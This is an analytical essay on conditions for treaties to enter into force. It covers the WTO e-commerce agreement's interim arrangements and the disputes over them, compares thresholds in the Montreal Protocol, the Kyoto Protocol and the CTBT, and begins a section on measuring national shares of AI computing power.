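The parties to the Government Procurement Agreement can keep its benefits to themselves because the WTO's founding treaty lists it in Annex 4. The participants in the Agreement on Electronic Commerce want their agreement listed there too, but the WTO's members have twice failed to agree to this. The participants have decided to go ahead anyway, with the WTO's Director-General and Secretariat helping to run the agreement. India, Pakistan and others object that the full membership never authorised this.

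### From joint statement to interim arrangements

The agreement began as a joint statement initiative. A group of WTO members announced their interest in e-commerce rules at the Buenos Aires ministerial conference in December 2017, and in January 2019 they committed to agreeing on some. Australia, Japan and Singapore led the talks. The whole membership had had a Work Programme on the subject since 1998, but Digital Watch's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce* describes it as exploratory and not meant for negotiation.

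According to Grieger's *WTO agreement on electronic commerce* (2024), the initiative attracted 91 participants accounting for more than 90 per cent of world trade. On 26 July 2024, 82 members agreed on a text that its sponsors called "stabilised" but not yet final. The United States was among the participants that did not agree to it, and the national security exception was a central question. In *What is behind the e-commerce standoff at the WTO*, Ungphakorn thought it would be almost impossible to persuade all WTO members to accept the text.

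In February 2025 and again that December, the participants in the e-commerce agreement asked the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, to add the agreement to Annex 4. Neither request got consensus. On 28 March 2026, at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, 66 members adopted interim arrangements instead. In a joint press release, DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), they put their share of global trade at about 70 per cent. The United States was not among the 66 and was still reviewing the agreement at the time, according to a Reuters report carried in Insider.gr's *ΠΟΕ*. India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey were not among them either.

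The governments that adopted the text in Yaoundé could not have brought it into force under the 90 per cent condition of the Information Technology Agreement, or even under the customary 80 per cent. They could go ahead without the United States because entry into force depends on the number of acceptances.

Ministers at the same conference let a related promise lapse. Since 1998, WTO members had agreed not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions such as streamed films and software downloads. The moratorium was temporary, and ministers renewed it at one conference after another. In 2024 they extended it until the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first (Digital Watch, *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*). The US Trade Representative's office said that only Brazil and Turkey had blocked a further extension (McLoone 2026, *US Blames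 Brazil, Turkey For Sinking E-Commerce Duty Deal*).

The lapse may have little immediate effect. The moratorium had expired twice before, in 1999 and 2003, and no member introduced such duties during the two years and nine months it was out of force, according to South Centre's *Unpacking the WTO MC13 Decision on the Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024). But far more trade is digital now, and some developing countries have long complained that the ban costs them customs revenue as films and software move from discs to downloads.

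In May, 19 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Argentina, promised one another that they would continue to charge no duties. The Nation reported that their pact took effect on 8 May, a day after the date on the text. They therefore did not wait for participation to reach a set level. They could start quickly because the promise only required them to carry on as before. The EU still argues that a WTO-wide moratorium is the only workable long-term solution.

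### What the parties promise one another

The WTO text of the e-commerce agreement contains few firm obligations for its length. A party may not deny legal effect to a contract, an invoice or a signature solely because it is electronic, except where the party's own laws provide otherwise. A government can therefore still require ink signatures on wills. Parties must also publish their customs forms online, prohibit misleading and fraudulent practices that harm online shoppers, limit spam and maintain a legal framework for personal data. A government can meet the last obligation with privacy laws for particular sectors.

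In many other clauses, a party "shall endeavour" to do something. Governments have to try to follow the United Nations model law on electronic commerce, to accept electronic forms at agencies other than customs, and to strengthen the bodies that respond to cyberattacks. A complaint under one of these clauses would be hard to win, since the complainant would have to show that the other government had not tried. The article on internet access is weaker still. In it, the parties recognise that people benefit from using the lawful services of their choice, but the text specifies that this does not require any party to adopt a particular measure. The agreement also has no general obligation to let data move freely across borders. Article 35 leaves "outstanding issues" for later negotiations.

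The ban on customs duties is firmer. Under Article 11.3, no party may impose them on transmissions "between a person of one Party and a person of another Party". Singapore could not charge duty on a film that a Japanese company streams to a customer in Singapore, though it could still collect sales tax. The parties are to review the article in the fifth year. The clause would mainly have prolonged a temporary promise while the moratorium was in force, but now that it has lapsed, the clause would bind the parties by treaty to a commitment that the rest of the membership no longer shares.

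The agreement does not stop Singapore from charging duty on a film streamed from India. But India could argue that the MFN rule does, because Article 3.2 preserves the parties' existing WTO obligations. The outcome might depend on whether the film is a good or a service, or on what Singapore has promised in its schedules. In more than 25 years of discussing e-commerce, WTO members have not agreed even on basic definitions, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *National security question at the heart of the WTO e-commerce deal*.

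Most of the other benefits are hard to keep from outsiders. A country that changes its law so that courts recognise electronic contracts is unlikely to write a separate law for contracts with Brazilians. Sharing these benefits places little burden on a government, as with the good regulatory practice that Hoekman and Sabel discuss. Even so, most of the roughly 90 governments in the talks came to favour reserving the benefits for signatories, according to WITA's *E-Commerce Deal at the WTO Is Suddenly Back in Play*. For much of the text, they can reserve only the right to enforce it, since non-parties cannot bring complaints.

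Free riding therefore does little damage to this agreement, and a small group can reasonably start it. The participants would have had more reason to want a coverage threshold if each had been opening a protected market to everyone.

The interim annex sends appeals to arbitration instead of to the idle Appellate Body, so a party that loses a dispute will find it harder to delay the result than India did in the tariff cases. But this arrangement will lapse for new disputes if WTO members add the agreement to the WTO rulebook through Annex 4. The agreement could then become harder to enforce, unless the Appellate Body is working by that time or the parties have agreed on arbitration in some other way.

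In other respects the obligations are easy to avoid. A party can leave on 60 days' notice, which is much easier than reversing a bound tariff. A developing country may postpone any provision for up to five years and then for another two, and other parties cannot bring a dispute over that provision in the meantime. Least-developed countries are exempt from all disputes for their first seven years. Article 34 also lets a government, when it or a partner joins, refuse to apply the agreement to that partner, so the United States could accept the agreement without taking on obligations to China.

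### Counting to 45

The agreement enters into force on the 30th day after the 45th acceptance. A single document from the EU counts as 27 acceptances. Whether the other governments could reach 45 without the EU depends on which of them one expects to accept.

| Governments counted | EU's acceptances | Other acceptances | Could the others reach 45 alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 that adopted the interim arrangements in March 2026 | 27 | 39 | No, six short |
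| 67 that had adopted them by June 2026 | 27 | 40 | No, five short |
| 73 that supported the text by June 2026 | 27 | 46 | Yes, with one to spare |

The figures of 67 and 73 come from eTrade for all, and the table assumes that both count the EU as 27. Among governments that have adopted the interim arrangements, the EU is indispensable. If the other supporters are also willing to accept, it is not quite indispensable, but 45 of the 46 supporters outside the EU would have to deposit their acceptances. The EU has no legal veto, because any WTO member may accept, but in practice it has something very close to one.

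China has no such position. Once the EU accepts, the agreement needs only 18 more acceptances, and China would supply one of them. The EU could reach 45 with Bahrain, Benin, Brunei, Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Costa Rica, The Gambia, Georgia, Iceland, the Kyrgyz Republic, Laos, Liechtenstein, Mauritius, Moldova, Mongolia, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Oman. China, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Canada and all three governments that led the talks, including Japan, could stay out. The text allows such a group, though it is unlikely to form on its own. Many of its members could also postpone provisions for up to seven years, so the agreement could start with few obligations in effect outside Europe.

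Whether the 40 governments listed in the March declaration could supply the required 45 acceptances depends on how the EU is counted. If its acceptance counted once, all 40 together would still be five short. If it counts 27 times, once for each member state, the EU and 18 of the others are enough. This makes the test a little like a coverage threshold, in that one large economy counts for more than a small one. But the EU's weight depends on its number of member states, not its trade, so the United States would count once if it joined, the same as Liechtenstein.

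A coverage threshold would have given China more leverage. The earlier rule, that a state is indispensable if its share is above 1 − T, assumes that everyone else is willing to join. If the willing governments together have only a share P, a state with share s is indispensable if s is greater than P − T, because the others would then fall short of T. If the participants, who have 70 per cent of world trade, had set a threshold of 60 per cent, any of them with more than 10 per cent could have stopped the agreement. China would very probably have been one of these. Under the head-count threshold it cannot hold out as it did over the expansion of the Information Technology Agreement. So far this has made little difference, because China adopted the interim arrangements and has defended them at the WTO.

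The most important acceptance is the EU's, without which 40 other acceptances would not be enough. On 13 July 2026 the European Commission proposed that the EU approve the agreement, but governments can do this only with the European Parliament's consent, according to the Parliament's *Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). The Parliament sometimes refuses, as it did in July 2012, when it rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement.

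The process has also been slow elsewhere. The Swiss government opened a public consultation on 14 October that runs until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have announced depositing an acceptance. The participants aim for the agreement to start in mid-2027. To start by the end of June, it needs its 45th acceptance by about the end of May.

### Why outsiders object to rules that do not bind them

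Under Article 3.1, the agreement places no obligations on non-participants, so India can keep regulating electronic signatures as it chooses. India objects to how groups of members make rules and to what other members lose as a result.

In a 2021 paper to the General Council, India and South Africa argued that joint statement initiatives in general have no mandate from the membership, and that bringing their results into the WTO without consensus would undermine the organisation. They said that any group could then introduce any subject it liked, and that difficult issues members had already agreed to negotiate, above all agriculture, would be pushed aside. Jane Kelsey, a New Zealand law professor, has also argued that the initiatives are illegitimate.

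The negotiations had no mandate, since the 1998 Work Programme did not authorise talks on a treaty and the members never agreed to start any. The consequences are less clear. Article X:9 of the WTO Agreement allows ministers to add an agreement to Annex 4 "upon the request of the Members parties to a trade agreement", which suggests that a group can conclude an agreement first and ask for admission afterwards. Admission requires consensus, but the article does not mention a mandate for the negotiations. A member therefore has good reason to refuse admission because there was no mandate, but that is a poor reason to say that the participants could not negotiate.

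Outsiders can also lose bargaining power, even when an agreement places no obligation on them. Suppose a group of exporting countries would gain 10 from digital rules that the whole WTO accepted. India says it will consent if they cut their farm subsidies, and they would lose 4 by doing so. They agree, because they still gain 6. Now suppose they can gain 7 by going ahead without India. India's consent would then add only 3, which is less than the 4 they would lose, so they refuse to cut the subsidies, and India loses the farm deal without giving up any legal right.

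Trade negotiators do make such links. Egypt, India and Pakistan tied their support for the interim finance deal to progress on access for their workers. According to the Reuters report, India has opposed a separate agreement on investment because it fears that this would weaken its bargaining power. But consensus gives the same power to all 166 members, and if each asks for 4, the exporters will not agree to anything. The veto has also brought India little in farm trade, where talks have been deadlocked for almost two decades, as Trade β Blog points out. This could mean that India had little leverage to lose, or that other governments expected to get their new rules without offering anything in return.

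Outsiders also complain that the participants are using institutions that belong to all WTO members. Under the agreement, governments deposit their acceptances with the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, and the Secretariat services the agreement, although many of the members that pay for the Secretariat have not joined. India raised its objections in a set of questions that Kanth (2026) quotes at length in *WTO*. It pointed out that the WTO Agreement makes the Director-General the depositary for that agreement and its annexes, and that the e-commerce agreement is not part of either. It also cited a rule against the staff taking instructions from an "external authority", and argued that a group of members acting without the rest is such an authority.

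The new committee on e-commerce is to report each year to the General Council, as the committees for Annex 4 agreements do. India also asked which rule had created the committee if it is a WTO body, and how it could carry out functions within the WTO if it is not.

The participants could have avoided part of this dispute by choosing one or more states as depositary, an option Third World Network notes. A depositary's work is largely clerical, since it receives the documents, counts them and informs the parties. If 45 governments sent their acceptances to Tokyo instead of Geneva, the agreement would start on the same day. The participants probably accepted a long legal argument over using Geneva because they wanted the agreement to look like part of the WTO while they kept trying to make it so, not because Geneva was convenient.

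Their public statements support this reading. The press release of 28 March calls the text the "WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce", and Japan's trade minister described it as a milestone of WTO rule-making, according to Third World Resurgence. The magazine objects that an "interim plurilateral" does not exist in the WTO. RSIS's *Re-examining Plurilateral Approaches Following the WTO's Recent Ministerial Conference in Cameroon* is more favourable to the agreement but also places it "technically outside of the WTO".

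### The General Council debate of July 2026

India and Pakistan put the matter on the agenda of the General Council on 14 and 15 July. Some members that usually support plurilateral agreements, including the United States and Brazil, joined them in asking about the agreement's legal status, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The American delegation said it was "*not* a WTO agreement". Pakistan said it did not object to the substance, but that the participants had not consulted other members about using the Director-General and the Secretariat. It also thought the arrangements prejudiced the separate talks on WTO reform.

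Singapore, China and the EU defended the arrangements. In EEAS's *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EU said that any member could have joined the talks and that their plenary meetings had been open to all. It argued that nothing in the WTO Agreement prevents members from bringing an agreement into force before it is added to Annex 4, and that nothing stops the Director-General from acting as depositary when the participants ask her to. The Secretariat had said much the same, citing the law of treaties and United Nations practice.

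The WTO Agreement does not directly address whether the Director-General may act as depositary for an agreement like this one, and the two sides disagree about what that means. India argues that the treaty lists what she may hold as depositary and that she needs a legal basis for anything more. The EU thinks she may take on the role unless a rule forbids it. Okonjo-Iweala, the Director-General, defended her decision on the same ground as the EU, but she also urged the participants to settle their position with the rest of the membership.

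The EU's argument is stronger on entry into force, since sovereign states do not need the WTO's permission to make a treaty on electronic signatures. Its case for using the Secretariat is weaker. Acting as depositary costs very little, but disputes could take up staff time for years, and the parties did not ask the other members that would help pay for that time. The EU also argued that the agreement does not diminish outsiders' rights. This answers the legal complaint but not the one about bargaining power, which does not depend on anyone having lost a right.

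The United States is less hostile to plurilateral agreements than it may sound. The day after the meeting, Kanth (2026) reported in *Trade* that the United States and its allies were pressing other members to join the smaller pact on customs duties. Kanth, who writes for an outlet critical of such initiatives, called that pact "apparently illegal" too. The United States can get duty-free treatment from the pact's members without accepting the rest of the e-commerce agreement, so it has one less reason to join that agreement.

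The coordinators of the e-commerce group circulated written replies to India's questions on 24 September, ahead of the General Council's October meeting. That meeting ended without decisions on WTO reform or the lapsed moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. The participants can continue without a decision because the agreement takes effect when enough of them have accepted it, so delay at the WTO hurts them less than delay in the European Parliament.

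### Services rules and investment facilitation

Other joint statement initiatives have taken different legal routes. In December 2021, 67 members concluded rules on how governments license and regulate service companies. Because they wrote the rules into their services schedules, they did not need a consensus on the agreement itself. The first changes took effect in 2024.

Participants in the services initiative had to accept that all WTO members would benefit. This was a small concession, because a clear and timely licensing procedure costs a government about the same whether it applies to the companies of 67 members or 166. The e-commerce group could have put some of its text into services schedules too, such as its annex on telecommunications, which closely follows the Reference Paper that governments added to their schedules in the 1990s. Rules on customs forms and consumer protection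 would have fitted less easily. Using schedules would also have meant giving up the exclusive benefits that most of the group's members wanted.

The agreement on investment facilitation, which aims to make approvals and procedures for foreign investors simpler and more transparent, can become part of the WTO rulebook only if it is added to Annex 4. Its 131 participants include 94 developing economies, 29 of them among the least developed. According to the EU, its benefits would go to all WTO members, whether or not they joined. The participants first asked for it to be added at the ministerial conference of February 2024. In Yaoundé, the EU says, "virtually all members but one" wanted to add it. India refused, and the agreement is still not in Annex 4.

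Outsiders' consent depends on more than whether they share in the benefits. India has opposed both the investment agreement, which would extend its benefits to outsiders, and the e-commerce agreement, which reserves them for the parties. India says investment is outside the WTO's mandate, and it wants general safeguards before members admit any particular plurilateral agreement. Improving the text of the investment agreement would not meet either objection, and wide support for the agreement has done little to win India's consent.

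The e-commerce arrangements could give the investment group another option. At her last press conference in Yaoundé, Okonjo-Iweala proposed that participants finish work on the investment agreement and submit both texts to the Secretariat while they waited for members to agree on a process, according to Third World Resurgence. A senior European diplomat told Reuters that the e-commerce decision was a signal to India that others would go ahead anyway if it used consensus to block progress. If the investment group did the same, India could still veto additions to Annex 4, but its veto would delay new agreements less.

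### India's guardrails

India began to change its position, or at least its tone, in Yaoundé, where it said it was open to discussing the subject as part of WTO reform. On 16 September 2026 it circulated "guiding principles" for developing safeguards on plurilateral agreements, without specifying what the safeguards would be. The paper followed a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, whose declaration recognised the need for "appropriate pathways" to bring such agreements into the WTO's legal framework. China, another BRICS member, opposes India's resistance to these agreements.

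Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether India has softened its position or only wants to seem more conciliatory. India had repeated its hard line in a paper only nine months before the proposal. It has not said whether it would accept safeguards on their own or only as part of a complete reform package. A package would take much longer, because the same talks cover subsidies, special treatment for developing countries and how the WTO makes decisions. All members want to keep the consensus rule, so India could veto any proposal, including its own.

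The African, Caribbean and Pacific group, which has 64 members at the WTO, took a position close to India's in a paper of 16 October. The group said that plurilateral agreements "must concern issues within the WTO mandate" and that members should not treat them as a fallback when consensus fails. Yet 40 of the 64 participate in the investment agreement, which India has kept out of Annex 4 partly on the same grounds.

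## Coverage thresholds in treaties that restrain states

Countries that stay out of the e-commerce agreement do little harm to those that join. In a treaty that limits pollution or weapons, an outsider can undo part of what the participants achieve and may benefit from their restraint. Governments have used coverage thresholds in such treaties too, but the treaty banning nuclear tests has a stricter condition, which names the states that must ratify it before it takes effect.

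### Restraint and free trade

A country often gains from cutting its own tariffs, since it pays less for imports. But when a country accepts a limit on an activity its government values, it usually bears the loss itself, while much of the benefit goes to others.

Besides free riding, countries outside a treaty may take over production that its members give up. Suppose ten countries each make 100 tonnes a year of a harmful chemical, and one of them cuts its output by 50 tonnes. If the other nine together make 30 tonnes more to supply its former customers, world output falls by only 20 tonnes. Economists call this shift in production leakage. Weapons raise a similar problem, since a government that stops testing warheads while a rival continues may fall behind.

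The distinction has exceptions. Abolishing a tariff can ruin a protected industry, and a state that leads in some technology may benefit if everyone stops developing it. For most governments, though, a limit on training advanced AI would be a restraint. A government that cuts its tariffs before others do at least gets cheaper imports, but one that limits its own industry too early may gain nothing, so it has a stronger reason to want a coverage threshold.

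### The Montreal Protocol and its trade bans

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits substances that damage the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers then used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The original text, in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required most parties to hold their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each step by ten years.

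Article 16 combined a head-count threshold with a coverage threshold. It required ratification by at least eleven states or regional organisations that together represented at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The European Economic Community's ratification did not count in addition to those of its member states.

The protocol had its eleventh ratification by 17 October 1988. The Community and seven of its members, including West Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, ratified together on 16 December. The consumption test therefore probably took longer to meet than the requirement for eleven ratifications. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date that Article 16 allowed.

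Article 4 restricted trade with countries outside the protocol. Parties had a year to ban imports of CFCs from those countries. They also had to list products containing CFCs and later ban imports of those products. They had to consider doing the same for goods made with CFCs but not containing them. They could not give new subsidies or export credits for equipment that would help those countries produce CFCs.

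An accounting rule made exports to non-parties unattractive. The protocol defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 exports to non-parties were no longer subtracted. Suppose a country made 100 tonnes in 1986 and exported 20, and so consumed 80. From July 1993 it could make 80 tonnes and consume 64. If it sold 16 tonnes to another party, its consumption would be 64, which is the limit. If it sold them to a non-party, its consumption would count as 80, and it would have to cut production or its own use by 16 tonnes.

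The threshold and the trade bans strengthened each other. In the earlier ten-country example, a country that joined lost 6 units a year, however many others had joined, and each of the other countries gained 1. Suppose an outsider now also loses 1 unit for every member that refuses to trade with it. When there are three members, an outsider loses 3 units from the bans, which is less than the 6 it would lose by joining, so it stays out. When there are seven, it would lose 7 by staying out, so it joins, and the last two countries have even more reason to follow.

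A threshold of seven therefore brings in all ten countries. If the treaty had started with three members, the ban would have been too weak to attract anyone else. No single country has a veto here, whereas in the free trade example only a threshold of ten ended free riding, and that gave every country a veto. This example leaves out what members lose by giving up trade with outsiders. Including those losses would raise the number of members needed.

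Members also had a reason to enforce the import ban, because it protected domestic producers, whose output the protocol limited, from competitors that faced no limit. However, the ban raised prices for users, as excluding foreign bidders does in public procurement.

Twenty more countries joined between January and early November 1989, before the import ban had to be in place. The timing fits the theory but does not show that the ban persuaded them, because governments were also worried about the ozone layer and many of the newcomers could delay their cuts. The threat of exclusion alone did not bring in China and India, which did not join until 1991 and 1992, after the parties had agreed to a fund that would help developing countries pay for substitutes.

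Under Article 4(8), parties could admit imports from a non-party if a meeting of the parties determined that the country fully complied with the limits and the trade rules and had supplied the data to prove it. The trade bans were therefore aimed at non-parties that did not restrain themselves.

The parties could later tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote if the majority represented at least half of all parties' total consumption. The decision bound every party. Participants in the technology agreement, by contrast, could add products only by consensus.

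### The Kyoto Protocol and Russia's 17 per cent

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. Under Article 25, it could take effect only after 55 parties to the United Nations climate convention had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of the 1990 carbon dioxide emissions of all industrialised countries.

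The Kyoto Protocol's negotiators fixed the emissions figures in advance, which avoided the kind of uncertainty that surrounded "world trade" in the Information Technology Agreement. A table issued with the protocol listed the 1990 emissions of the 34 industrialised parties that had reported them by the day the protocol was adopted. The United States had 36.1 per cent of the total, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5 and Germany 7.4. Ukraine accepted a cap but was not in the table, so its ratification did not count towards the emissions threshold.

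The Kyoto Protocol's threshold was 55 per cent of industrialised countries' emissions, so a state needed a share of more than 45 per cent to block it alone, and at the start no state had one. When President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, the share that any other state needed to block it fell.

| Industrialised countries taking part | Share of 1990 emissions (%) | Enough for 55 per cent? |
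|---|---|---|
| All except the United States | 63.9 | Yes |
| All except the United States and Japan | 55.3 | Yes, barely |
| All except the United States and Russia | 46.5 | No |
| All except the United States and Australia | 61.8 | Yes |
| All except the United States, Australia and Japan | 53.2 | No |

Without the United States, the other states' combined share of emissions exceeded the threshold by only 8.9 percentage points. Russia's share was almost twice that, so the protocol could not enter into force without it. The threshold had looked modest, but it now required 86 per cent of the remaining emissions. Australia also stayed out until 2007, which made Japan indispensable as well, but Japan ratified in 2002. The required number of states was reached without difficulty. Iceland was the 55th state to ratify, according to Cliffipedia's *List of parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, and it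 had about 0.02 per cent of the group's emissions. By 2004 the protocol needed only Russia's ratification to enter into force.

Ratification cost Russia little because its cap was its 1990 level and its industry had shrunk since the end of the Soviet Union. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) estimated that Soviet emissions in 1990 had been twice Russia's then-current level, and expected Russia to earn billions of dollars by selling unused emission quotas. The absence of the United States, potentially the largest buyer, probably made those earnings less likely. The fixed base year also gave Russia more weight in the threshold, since its 1990 emissions still counted after many of the factories that produced them had closed.

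Russia was also trying to join the WTO, whose members could each demand a separate agreement with an applicant. On 21 May 2004 the EU signed its agreement with Russia and dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). President Vladimir Putin said the EU had met Russia halfway. "We will speed up Russia's movement toward the Kyoto Protocol's ratification," he told reporters, according to DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO*.

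Putin denied that this was a bargain. Frontline's *A new beginning* quotes him as saying that Russia "did not package the issues of WTO and the Kyoto Protocol", and he added that parliament might not approve the treaty. Analysts did not believe him. The Moscow economist Mikhail Delyagin thought that Russia had promised to ratify in return for EU support, and the Carnegie Endowment had advised Russia to use Kyoto to obtain that support. Putin's own remark to reporters supports both accounts of an exchange. The gain was limited, though, because Russia still needed agreements with the United States, China and Japan, and did not join the WTO until 2012.

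Russia ratified later in 2004, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005. It did not bind the United States, which had produced more than a third of the group's 1990 emissions. China was a party but, as a developing country, had no cap.

The Kyoto Protocol's threshold was also a better measure of participation than of restraint. More than a quarter of the emissions that counted towards it came from Russia, whose cap did not require it to cut emissions. The United States had objected to weak offers in the telecoms talks for a similar reason. Kyoto also had no trade bans like those in the Montreal Protocol, so a country could stay out without losing access to the participants' markets.

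### Forty-four named states and the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that a 1963 treaty had left legal. States negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament, but India blocked the consensus needed to adopt it there. Supporters therefore took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996.

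This avoided India's veto over adoption, but India could still block the treaty from taking effect. Under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect 180 days after all the states in its Annex 2 have ratified it (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). The annex names 44 states, including India, that had nuclear power or research reactors at the time of the negotiations.

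The treaty has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to the CTBTO (2026), the commission preparing for its entry into force. Of the 44 named states, 35 have ratified. The United States, Russia, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but have no ratification in effect, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists only eight of these nine states, omitting Russia, which ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023.

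The other 144 ratifications do not bring the treaty closer to taking effect. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, and nine more ratifications were still needed.

Several of the nine have reasons for not ratifying that depend on what others in the group do. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification. Russia said it revoked its ratification because the United States had not ratified. India is unlikely to accept a ban that does not bind China and Pakistan. Requiring every rival to ratify before the treaty takes effect should reassure each of them that the others will be bound too, but it also allows each to wait for the rest.

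The treaty has no procedure for taking effect without the listed states that have not ratified it. While it is not in force, the states that have ratified can hold conferences, but these can only decide by consensus on measures "to accelerate the ratification process". They cannot remove a state from the list, because Article VII allows amendments only after the treaty is in force.

Some supporters have proposed applying the CTBT provisionally, and the Acronym Institute set out the case for this in 2003. The general law of treaties permits provisional application if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The CTBT has no such clause, so holdouts that took part in the negotiations could object. Willing states could write a new treaty with an easier condition for entry into force, but it would not bind the states whose tests matter most.

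### What has restrained testing

Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the five decades before 1996. The CTBTO has counted tests on only ten occasions since then. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea is the only country to have tested this century.

National moratoria on nuclear testing began before the treaty. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 and the United States in 1992. These moratoria depend on what other states do. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reports that Russia has promised not to test as long as the United States does not, and that Russia's representative at the International Atomic Energy Agency has repeated that Russia would respond to any test.

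The moratoria are easier to sustain because a nuclear test is hard to hide. The CTBTO's network measures shockwaves in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles. More than 90 per cent of its 337 facilities are working, and it detected all of North Korea's declared tests. Governments built the network in advance to prepare for the treaty's entry into force. The commission's head, Robert Floyd, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Russia still runs its 32 facilities and sends the data to Vienna.

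No state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force, so monitors might detect a suspicious event without being able to send anyone to examine the site. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were practising an inspection in Namibia when Floyd gave the interview.

The leading nuclear powers may also have their own reasons for restraint. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that some specialists think other countries would test if the United States did, giving them a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The moratorium is therefore less of a sacrifice for the United States than a limit normally is, although China has less reason to want the current gap in knowledge to last.

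The treaty's effects are hard to separate from those of the moratoria and of national interest. The treaty has probably strengthened the taboo although it has not taken effect, but the moratoria depend on the continued commitment of the governments that declared them. In October 2025 President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests, and Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that later statements by his officials did not settle the matter. Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that a resumption of testing could set off an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

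### Vetoes, absent states and withdrawals

| Condition | Who has a veto | Who can be left out | If a key state withdraws after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share alone: Information Technology Agreement, about 90 per cent | States with more than about 10 per cent, and groups that together have that much | States that together have no more than about 10 per cent | The others' zero tariffs remain |
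| Share and number: Montreal and Kyoto | States or groups that the others cannot replace in the share, and enough small states to defeat the head count | Even the largest state, if the rest reach the share | The treaty continues, and under Montreal the state that left faces the trade bans |
| Named states: CTBT | Each of the 44 | Any state not on the list | The treaty would continue |

In a combined condition, the minimum number of ratifications stops a few large states from bringing a treaty into force alone. Under a test based only on emissions, the United States, Russia and Japan could have brought Kyoto into force by themselves, since they accounted for 62 per cent of the emissions counted. In practice, the required number of ratifications delayed neither Kyoto nor Montreal.

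A coverage threshold treats one state's share as a substitute for another's. This works fairly well for pollution, because a tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is made. It works less well for weapons. Pakistan, for example, cares whether India stops testing, and several other countries with reactors could not make up for India's absence by joining. A list of named states meets that concern, but the CTBT's list also gave a veto over the treaty's entry into force to governments that had never tested a nuclear weapon, such as Egypt and Iran.

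A share-based condition would have removed those vetoes, but the treaty might still not have entered into force. The United States had carried out about half of all nuclear tests before 1996, so a treaty that required ratification by states with two-thirds of past tests would still have needed the United States. A lower threshold could have let the treaty take effect without it, but Russia and China would then have had to accept a ban that did not bind their main rival.

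A named state can also undo progress before a treaty takes effect. When Russia revoked its ratification of the CTBT, the number of ratifications among the 44 named states fell from 36 to 35. After entry into force, a state's withdrawal would not stop the treaty. The CTBT would allow a party to leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but the ban would still bind the others. Kyoto allowed a party to withdraw on a year's notice once it had been bound for three years. Canada left in 2012, and the protocol remained in force.

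This follows a general rule in Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980). Unless a treaty provides otherwise, it does not end merely because the number of parties falls below the number needed to start it. The article covers the number of parties, not their share of any total, but neither Kyoto nor Montreal has a clause that would end it if coverage fell. A state whose membership was needed to start a treaty can therefore leave later without ending it.

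The remaining parties may then be restrained while a major rival is not. Each can decide to leave too, and under the CTBT a rival's withdrawal followed by a test would be an obvious ground for doing so. Drafters could instead suspend the limits automatically if coverage fell below the threshold, as China proposed for the technology agreement. That would protect the states that had kept their promises, but any state whose share was still needed to meet the threshold could release everyone from the limits by leaving.

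## Measuring coverage for limits on AI

To set a coverage threshold, governments need a total and each state's share of it. The WTO Secretariat had trade statistics and Kyoto's negotiators had a table of 1990 emissions, but governments have no agreed figures for advanced AI. They could measure installed computing power, production of advanced chips and chip-making machines, the number of developers or models above a certain amount of training, or the capability of the models. China has about 5 per cent on one published count and 45 per cent on another, so whether it has a veto could depend on the measure chosen.

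### Installed computing power

AI data centres run on specialised chips, and researchers measure a country's computing power, or "compute", by adding up the operations its chips could perform each second. They often convert the total into H100-equivalents, named after the H100, a chip released by the American company Nvidia in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

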